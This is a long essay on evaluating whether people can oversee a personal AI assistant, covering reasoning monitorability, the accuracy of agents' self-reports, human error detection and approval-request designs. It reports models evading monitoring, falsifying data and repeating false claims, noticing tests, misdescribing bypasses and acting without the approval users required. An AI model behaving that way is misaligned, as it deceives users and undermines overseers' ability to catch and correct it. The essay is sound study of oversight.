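Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, so findings about that model are directly relevant to a personal assistant. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the extent to which a reader, usually another model, can work out from the available record what a model did or what influenced it. Reasoning can be unfaithful in some respects and still be monitorable if it reveals enough.

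OpenAI measures monitorability by giving a second model, the monitor, part of the record and asking it a question, such as whether an inserted hint changed the answer. The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of clean cases it clears. A monitor that gets 80% of each right scores 0.64, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Judged on its reasoning alone, Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the evidence and is sometimes empty or nearly so. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra reasoned longer. The gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in one where a patient's opinion could sway the answer to a health question. In those tests, OpenAI's change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning looked like an independent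 justification.

Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, the opposite of what Young's comparison would suggest. An evaluator can't assume that the raw reasoning always reveals more than the answer.

The monitor in these tests was a capable model reading the full reasoning at high effort, and a person skimming a summary would presumably do worse. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. It can also do many more tasks without any written reasoning, which may matter more to ordinary users because there may be nothing to display for those tasks.

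In May 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning as a good reflection of what the model went on to do. A month later, it reported that Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser than that of earlier models and contained more jargon. Such reasoning could be of little use to a traveller even if it accurately reflected the model's decision.

Some researchers expect the problem to get worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can repeat internal computation without writing out the intermediate steps. The safety experts it quotes were less worried about Astra than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until people cannot understand a model's reasoning at all.

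### Reports of the assistant's own actions

When an assistant says "I've sent the reply," the user can check the sent folder. Many users won't, so it matters how often such claims about actions are false.

OpenAI tests this with coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonest behaviour. It checks the final message for false statements about what the model did, which tools it had access to, what it verified, or whether work is continuing in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra.

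A simpler test gives the model a task that normally requires a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that it couldn't search. The main part of the system card reports a failure rate for Sol ten times Astra's, while a later appendix on dots gives 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly fifty. OpenAI had revised some of its alignment tests in the meantime, which may explain the difference. Astra failed in 2.5% to 3.3% of runs with simulated time limits, which were meant to explore how a dot's persistence affects behaviour.

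These are a company's tests of its own model. They also leave out the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour, so the rates in everyday use could well be lower. Still, the difference between the models is large enough to matter to a user. A traveller who asks for current hotel prices could get a confident answer from an assistant that failed to look them up, and this would have been far more likely with Sol.

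Asking the assistant follow-up questions may not help. In Apollo Research's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections. Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, partly because its reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested.

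Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any previous Claude model to fail to report flawed code. Recent models' accounts of what they did therefore seem to have become more accurate, even though Astra's reasoning has become less informative about why it acted. For a particular email or payment, the sent folder or bank statement is better evidence than the assistant's account or its reasoning.

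### Errors that unfaithful reasoning can still expose

Defenders of displayed reasoning reply that it can be useful without being faithful. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that reasoning doesn't have to mirror a model's internal computation as long as it correlates with behaviour that matters for safety. The Astra tests support this view, because monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs.

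For the conference trip, how much the displayed reasoning helps depends on the error. If the reasoning contains a wrong date, the traveller can catch it before the assistant pays for anything, even if the reasoning doesn't fully explain the booking. The traveller can catch a wrong price or recipient the same way, and an action trace will usually show these errors too. OpenAI likewise judges that looking at actions alone would reveal many highly destructive ones.

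Missing steps are harder to spot than false ones. If the assistant never checked the cancellation terms, its reasoning would contain nothing false for the traveller to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted flaws into AI explanations of moral judgements about situations shown in pictures. They showed each of 800 people one explanation and asked whether it contained an error.

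| Explanation | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% |
| Included an invented detail | 66.3% |
| Left out an important step | 39.4% |
| Had no inserted flaw | 15.5% |

Since 15.5% reported an error where there was none, the rate for omissions is only about 24 percentage points above the rate of false alarms. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in reasoning that six models produced without tampering. In both moral judgements and hotel bookings, the reader has to think of the missing item without help, though the two tasks are very different.

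Mild wording can also mislead careful readers. In a test with impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra often described a workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol was more explicit that it was bypassing the constraint. A user without technical knowledge could read Astra's description and see nothing wrong.

A hidden influence can leave no clue in the displayed reasoning. If planted text settled the choice of hotel, the assistant may still say that the hotel is close to the venue, and everything on the screen may be true. Some evidence suggests that blatant influences are more likely to show up. Under Young's stricter judge, hints about unauthorised access were acknowledged most often. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and less than 2% of helpful ones, though this result comes from one model solving logic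 puzzles.

The defenders of displayed reasoning are therefore right that it can warn the user about mistaken facts and assumptions earlier than an action trace would. They have a weaker case for omissions, and almost no case for influences that the reasoning never mentions, which an evaluator has to find by experiment.

### Changing one input

An evaluator can adapt the planted hint to a real assistant, using a test account that can't spend real money. The task should involve a close choice, such as picking between two similar hotels. The evaluator runs it many times, clearing the assistant's memory between runs, and each time records the choice, the displayed reasoning, the final message and the reply to "Why did you choose this hotel?" The evaluator then repeats the runs with one change, such as an added email in which a colleague praises Hotel B.

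| | Explanation cites the email as a reason | Explanation doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices shift towards Hotel B | Consistent with a faithful explanation | Hidden influence |
| Choices don't shift | The explanation probably overstates the email's role | No sign of influence |

An assistant can choose differently when given the same request twice, so separating the effect of the email from chance takes many runs. Suppose the assistant picks Hotel B in 10 of 100 runs without the email and in 60 of 100 with it. The email then accounts for about 50 of those 60 choices. If the explanation mentions the email in only 15 of the 60, it reveals the email's influence in at most about 30% (15/50) of the cases where the email made the difference.

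Other inputs are worth trying besides the colleague's email. Young's results suggest adding a stored memory that the user chose Hotel B last time, and adding a harmless line of text to the hotel's web page would test whether planted instructions can affect the assistant. The evaluator should also change something that ought to affect the booking, such as the date of the conference. If the booking moves to the new week but the explanation still refers to the old one, the explanation doesn't describe the decision.

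Mehta's false alarms are a reason to also ask the assistant what influenced it in the unchanged runs. If it says that a colleague's email influenced it when the inbox contains no such email, its yes in the other runs is very weak evidence that the email had an effect. The displayed reasoning, the final message and the reply to "why" each need a separate score, because an influence can appear in one and not the others.

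## Checking whether people find errors in what they are shown

Even an accurate display protects a traveller only if the traveller looks at it and notices what is wrong. Overreliance means accepting an AI output or action that the user should have rejected, such as paying for a hotel when the screen shows dates a week too late.

Researchers worried about how well people supervise automation long before AI assistants existed. The classic account is Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983). *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that when a machine takes over routine work, people become its supervisors but lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later researchers added that people monitor a reliable system less closely. Someone whose assistant has booked ten trips correctly may check the eleventh less carefully.

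### Whether people look at all

Search engines provide some of the best data on whether people check what an AI tells them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to share it. According to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*, 58% of them ran at least one search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. When a summary appeared, users clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When no summary appeared, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

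The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that Pew's data covered nearly 69,000 searches. The headline describes the 1 percent as a share of users, but Pew counted visits, and someone who ignores the sources in most searches may still open one now and then. Many searches, such as one for a museum's closing time, also don't need checking. Still, the figure shows that offering people a source doesn't mean they will read it.

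There is little public data on how often people open an assistant's reasoning panel. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) reports usage counts for a tool that explains possible security flaws to programmers. Of 16 participants, 6 opened the optional longer explanation, 12 times in all, while 12 opened explanations of individual steps, 134 times in all. People seem more willing to open a short explanation attached to something specific than a long general one. But because this was a study of explanations, participants probably opened more of them than they would have outside the study, and the counts don't show whether opening them helped.

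In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), people who stayed to watch an agent's reasoning as it appeared had trouble picking out the key decisions and even more trouble thinking of alternatives.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about when they stop checking. The users checked less when the stakes seemed low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had done well so far. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Much of this is sensible, since checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. But several didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong, which in one case was a citation to an article that didn't exist.

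### Explanations that persuade

Showing people more can make them less likely to correct the AI. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, 752 people played hiring managers. Each judged 40 candidates, once alone and again after seeing an AI's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two scores, one for education and one for experience. For the last 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which counted more toward the outcome than either of the others. The AI never had this score, and the researchers told participants so. Some participants saw only a spinner before the recommendation, while others saw brief or extensive reasoning.

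| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants who knew more than the AI disagreed with it in 22.7% of cases when it showed no reasoning and in 18.7% when it showed brief reasoning, a drop of about one-sixth. The extra score still made everyone more accurate, but it helped less when the AI showed its reasoning. Brief reasoning raised agreement about as much as extensive reasoning.

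The traveller is in a similar position. They know that the conference has moved to June, but the assistant doesn't. A fluent paragraph about how close the hotel is to the venue gives them another reason to accept the May booking.

The reasoning participants saw in this experiment was more polished than a model's raw chain of thought. For the extensive version, the researchers asked a model to rewrite the original as three reasons supporting the final decision. For the brief version, they asked for a clear decision without undecided wording. Raw reasoning often contains doubts and false starts, which might have made participants more careful. The results therefore apply more directly to the tidy summaries that many assistants display than to raw reasoning.

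A confident tone may also discourage people from looking for errors. Besides inserting flaws into explanations of moral judgements, Park and colleagues varied how certain the explanations sounded, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some and "definitely" in others. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These rates appear to include explanations with no inserted flaw, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. Tone barely changed how much readers agreed with the model or trusted it.

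Readers who missed a flaw in an explanation rated it almost as highly as readers of flawless explanations did. On a seven-point scale, they rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, compared with 4.21 and 3.23 for flawless explanations. Readers who spotted the flaw rated their agreement at 3.30 and their trust at 1.99. When an explanation left out a step, readers both overlooked the gap and reported high agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases, about twice the rate for contradictions or invented details.

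It's hard to tell from these results whether agreeing with a verdict makes readers check the argument less closely, or whether seeing no flaw in the argument makes them more likely to agree. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreement causes inattention. They chose moral judgements as a worst case because readers can't easily verify the verdict independently. A hotel date is easier to check, since the traveller can compare it with the invitation.

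### Small errors in an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people checking the work of a browsing agent, which is closer to what a personal assistant does. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI for several tasks at once. The person and the agent together got one of nine completed attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, and five of ten when collecting recipes.

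Participants did worst when working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, getting 10 of 12 attempts wrong. In six of these attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three ended up with the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. In the one failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log.

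The researchers then tried three shorter displays on 12 people, eight of whom had been in the first study. The displays were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers identified | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
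| Text with links | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

Participants did different tasks with each display, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a diagram of the plan won't show that error.

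For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification and the full log in a new display that linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for four.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
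| Average confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with the old display and the same number with the new one. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants rejected fewer correct answers. The new display therefore seems to have made people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors.

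With so few participants, even the gain in speed is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence when people missed an error runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, so it only just excludes zero.

The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own log recorded as met, even when the log was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A tick beside "hotel matches conference dates" would be worse than no tick if the only evidence for it were the assistant's own mistaken log.

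### Checks that don't test the right thing

People may also check an AI's work and still miss the error. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people who could program in Python each use a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic tests, and in two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

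Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether they had fixed the defect or missed it.

Most participants had made some effort to check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

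| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task contained a silent defect | 71 | |
| Participant did more than run the required tests | 65 | 92% |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Participant recognised what the evidence meant | 30 | 86% |
| Participant fixed the defect | 26 | 87% |

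They fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop came where participants had to work out what might be wrong. In one task, code meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, and asking the agent to "check" the code might not either. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

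Rereading the assistant's summary of a trip and asking it whether everything is right are both general checks. Comparing the hotel's check-in date with the date in the organiser's email tests for a particular mistake, such as a booking for the wrong week. Evaluators should record which kind of check people make, because how often people open the log or ask a question is weak evidence of whether they would catch such a mistake.

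Confidence is an even worse measure. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with other ratings by the same person. Among the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed another, the average rating was 0.93 points higher for the task where they caught the defect. Participants also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

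### Failures that users report and failures they miss

Researchers who plant an error know when someone misses it, but people outside the laboratory can report only the failures they notice. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities devoted to AI agents and related tools. They used a language model to help find 4,367 posts about agents carrying out a task in a way the user hadn't expected.

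The most common complaint, at 15.4% of the 6,623 failures in those posts, was that agents kept running without making progress. In 10.3% of the failures, the agent gave a false account of its own actions. One user discovered later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each respondent read descriptions of five kinds of failure and rated how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Across 23 kinds of failure, those rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Respondents rated bypassing a security control and exposing private information as the most serious.

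Only one of the 14 people asked about exposed information reported experiencing it, while 13 of 16 reported excessive flattery or apology. We can't tell from the survey whether leaks are rare or people rarely find out about them. Users can see flattery in the conversation itself, but a traveller whose assistant sends a passport number to the wrong hotel may never know.

People also have trouble recalling failures. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any examples, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one that fitted the definition. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, though most of those who later read a description of it said they had experienced it.

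These are people's opinions about what they would notice, not measurements of what they missed. The link between how serious a failure is considered and how hard it is to notice may arise partly because people consider hidden failures more serious. Most of the posts also came from people using coding agents. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't treat few complaints about leaks or false reports as evidence that these failures are rare.

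### Conditions that help people find errors

More encouragingly, participants in the coding study readily found defects when the automatic tests failed and a comment identified the problem. The failures were hard to ignore because participants had to pass the tests before moving on. A booking screen could similarly stop the user from continuing while the hotel dates and the conference dates don't match.

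A visible failure may also make people more careful briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task had come in between. But the second group had only six people, and participants did about equally well overall on silent defects before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, one obvious mistake by an assistant won't keep its user alert for long.

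Expertise also helps. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so frequent users of assistants may be no better than newcomers at catching mistakes. For a trip, the relevant expertise is probably knowledge of the trip. Travellers usually have that, but they are less likely to know visa rules well or whether an insurance policy covers a missed connection.

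Feedback may improve people's checks without making their confidence more accurate. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. In the next three, participants fixed 51.4% of the silent defects, up from 27.8%. They aimed their checks better but didn't check more often, and their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from learning that the study contained traps.

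*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) divided long reasoning into labelled phases with short summaries, and let readers open the original text behind each one. In a study, 18 participants understood the model's reasoning more accurately with these displays than with the raw text, and felt that it took less effort. But people can understand a model's strategy and still miss its mistake. The flowchart tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also presented the process clearly, and people using it found the fewest errors.

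Signs of doubt might also help people find errors. Chen and colleagues note that raw reasoning tends to contain inconsistencies and expressions of uncertainty. They cite Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, for the idea that seeing reasoning may help people gauge an AI's accuracy and reject its wrong answers. Chen and colleagues' own experiment doesn't really test this idea, because they edited out most of the doubt. In Park and colleagues' study, people reported errors less often when explanations were confident, which gives the idea some support, though the reservation about false alarms still applies.

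Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Dissanayake and colleagues describe "cognitive forcing functions", which prompt people to think more deliberately about a problem before or while they receive AI help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argued in 2021 that such measures can reduce overreliance. Chen and colleagues used one by having participants make their own decision before they saw the AI's, but seeing the AI's reasoning still made participants agree with it more. Forced deliberation evidently doesn't remove the persuasive effect of an explanation, though the experiment can't show whether participants would have agreed even more if they hadn't had to decide first, since all of them did.

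It may help more to show people what an agent has assumed or failed to find. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. One preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, whereas the other displays made the results seem more certain than they were. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* describes a similar tool, Sidecar, which reads an agent's work as it happens and shows cards naming choices the user never specified, such as how the agent interpreted an ambiguous instruction.

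Software that produces such lists will miss things too. Park and colleagues asked AI models to find the same flaws they had shown people, and omissions were again the hardest to detect. A model caught 31% of the omissions when given a general question and 79% when given a list of error types to look for. Under both prompts, it raised false alarms on 20% of flawless explanations. When asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Users would soon learn to ignore the warnings if an assistant kept reporting gaps that didn't exist.

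### What separates helpful displays from harmful ones

The displays that helped people find errors mostly looked different when something was wrong, while those that encouraged overreliance tended to look much the same either way. A test is marked as failed only when the code fails it, and "I estimated the youth price" appears only when the agent didn't find that price. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the reasoning supported the AI's recommendation even when the recommendation was wrong, and the flowchart could show a sensible plan even when the answer was wrong.

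Suppose that 10% of hotel bookings are wrong and that the assistant puts a green tick beside the dates. The rates here are made up. If the tick comes from the assistant's own log, it might appear on 95% of correct bookings and 90% of wrong ones. The chance that a booking with a tick is wrong is then

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

The tick has told the user almost nothing. If ordinary software instead compares the hotel's confirmation with the organiser's email, the tick might still appear on 95% of correct bookings but on only 20% of wrong ones. The chance falls to

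(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

The two ticks look identical, and a user would probably feel equally reassured by both. If the uninformative tick makes the user stop comparing the dates, the display does harm. A display can therefore be clear and pleasant to use without helping people catch mistakes. The same applies to displayed reasoning, which can be persuasive even when it doesn't reflect how the assistant reached its answer.

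A good display also makes it easy to compare the details that would reveal an error. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues weighed the effort of checking against the apparent stakes, so people are more likely to check if it takes only a few seconds. For the trip, the assistant could put "Hotel: 12–14 June" directly beside "Conference: 5–6 June", each copied from its source, and add below, "I assumed that you are travelling alone" and "I could not find the cancellation terms". The traveller then doesn't have to reconstruct the assistant's work or guess what is missing.

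Listing an assistant's assumptions may still fail if the list grows too long. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study found even the improved display overwhelming, and one predicted that they would check only some of the requirements in practice. Designers have to choose which assumptions to show, and an assistant can't list a mistaken assumption that it doesn't recognise.

### How far small studies and coding tasks apply

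Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies had 12 participants each, all from a large technology firm and familiar with agents. Groups this small can reveal the kinds of mistakes people make, such as trusting a log over the contents of a cart, but they can't establish how common those mistakes are or rule out a moderate benefit from a new display. Participants in the last study could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, so a better display might make more difference at home than it did in the study.

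The coding study's 39% rate (28 of 71 tasks) is also imprecise. A simple 95% interval runs from about 28% to 51%, and it should be somewhat wider because most participants contributed two tasks. The choice of defect mattered even more, as participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. A different set of six tasks could easily have produced a very different average, so 39% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a traveller notices a wrong date.

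These studies probably make people look more careful than they are at home. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants directly whether each answer was correct, and Park and colleagues asked whether the explanation contained an error. Assistants seldom ask such questions, and their users are often doing something else. The planted errors were also frequent. Half the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong, whereas someone with a good assistant may go weeks without seeing a mistake. According to Bainbridge, this makes it harder to stay ready for one.

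Other features of the studies may have led participants to miss errors they would catch in their own affairs. They were checking a stranger's aquarium trip or a piece of practice code, and one programmer said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. People care more about their own money and plans, so a traveller could well notice a wrong date for their own trip more reliably than these participants noticed that a ticket price was an estimate.

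The exact rates therefore don't apply to everyday assistants, but some of the patterns are more likely to. The coding study and the last Magentic-UI study used very different tasks and displays, but in both, people missed errors while highly confident. People also had trouble with missing information in both moral explanations and web searches. An evaluator has good reason to expect these problems with a personal assistant, and would need to plant errors in realistic bookings, emails and payments to measure how large they are.

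## Checking whether approval requests stop unwanted actions

An assistant that sends an approval request waits for the user's answer before acting, whereas a user may never open a log. But the user still has to tell good actions from bad ones, sometimes dozens of times a day and usually while doing something else.

Users also have to notice overreach, when the assistant tries to do something beyond the task they gave it. A traveller who asked for a flight and a hotel may also get a request to approve buying an airport lounge pass. The request may contain no wrong date or price to notice, so the traveller has to decide whether the assistant should be buying the pass at all.

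### Asking, reviewing and setting rules

The simplest design asks every time. The software pauses before each action, and the user allows or denies it.

An assistant can instead use an automated reviewer, a model that compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. The reviewer lets ordinary actions through and either blocks the rest or escalates them to the user. The traveller would see no approval request when the assistant adds the flight to the calendar, but might see one before it pays.

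With standing rules, the user decides in advance, and software applies that decision to every later action of the same kind. If the rule is "ask", the user still gets an approval request each time.

Commercial products mix these designs, and their labels can mislead. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that the products tended either to ask often or to use an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. They couldn't set any permissions in its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without asking.

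The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude once created an email draft without asking, and explained that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. A draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen that setting would expect to be asked first. An evaluator should therefore try real actions under each setting before measuring how well people respond to approval requests.

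A rule typed into a chat is also less reliable than one that ordinary software enforces, because the model may not follow it. Summer Yue had told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her email anyway.

### What a high approval rate shows

The 93% approval rate in the earlier hotel example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

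As in the hotel example, the rate alone doesn't show whether people are paying attention, because they may have few bad actions to refuse. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. We would expect more rejections of plans even if users read both equally carefully, because a plan contains many steps to disagree with and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people push back when they read something properly.

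Planting a bad action gives much better evidence of whether approval requests stop unwanted actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

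Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have grown used to clicking "approve". Some of the drop could also occur because testers who reach 50 prompts differ from those who don't, for example by working faster and reading less.

The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so the two together would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

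These are a company's own figures, published to justify making automated review the default. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. They were also reviewing shell commands, which are hard to read, whereas most people understand a request to pay $900. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for travellers approving payments. Unlike the 97% alone, it does show that people can approve plainly dangerous actions at a high rate.

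### Lessons from older warnings

Researchers found similar problems with computer security warnings long before AI agents existed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues summarise that work in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Studies found that people paid limited attention to permission screens on Android phones and often didn't understand them. Research on browser warnings and other security dialogues found that people can pay less attention to them after seeing them repeatedly, an effect known as habituation.

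The same research found that a warning's appearance and wording change how people respond, so a low catch rate is partly due to the warning's design. An agent's request is harder to judge than an Android permission in one respect. A phone app asks for access to something fixed, such as the camera, while an agent chooses its actions as it goes, so the user has to work out both what the action will do and whether it fits the task.

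Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

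More encouragingly, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, they save their attention for the requests that matter, and an average catch rate understates their protection. But Anthropic's testers mostly approved a command of this kind. People probably overstate how careful they are, and Salerno and colleagues likewise suspect that more people grew careless than admitted it.

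### How users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

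Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users are still watching.

The interruptions are weaker evidence that users are catching harmful actions. The company found that the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that runs without approvals also gives its user more occasions to interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the product, so the figures may partly reflect who kept using it.

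The two forms of control also protect against different things. A traveller who interrupts an hour of research into the wrong city loses very little, but interrupting doesn't help with an email that the assistant wrote and sent in three seconds.

Many users eventually switch requests off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. An assistant that asks too often can therefore lead users to turn off all requests, including those they would have refused.

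### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested all three designs on everyday tasks with 113 people who had no professional software background.

Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of travel, from the morning's email to the evening after the trip. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks the participant had supposedly given it. The other seven were overreach.

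One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a group of 44, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and escalated ten. The remaining 35 set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private information. Actions outside those four categories ran automatically.

| | Asked every time | Automated review | Standing rules |
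|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most necessary actions under all three designs.

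In the middle column, the reviewer correctly escalated all seven overreaching actions, but people then approved almost half of them. The 53.9% and the 59.6% therefore both measure how often people refuse when asked, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Surprisingly, seeing fewer requests also didn't make people more careful. Seven of the ten requests in the automated group were for overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the group that saw everything, and filtering out most of the harmless requests might be expected to help users concentrate. But 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so we can't infer much from this result about Turan's simulated reviewer, who wore out after a fixed number of reviews.

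Participants' answers varied widely by action. The standing-rules column below covers only requests that an "ask" rule sent back to the participant.

| Request | Asked every time | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
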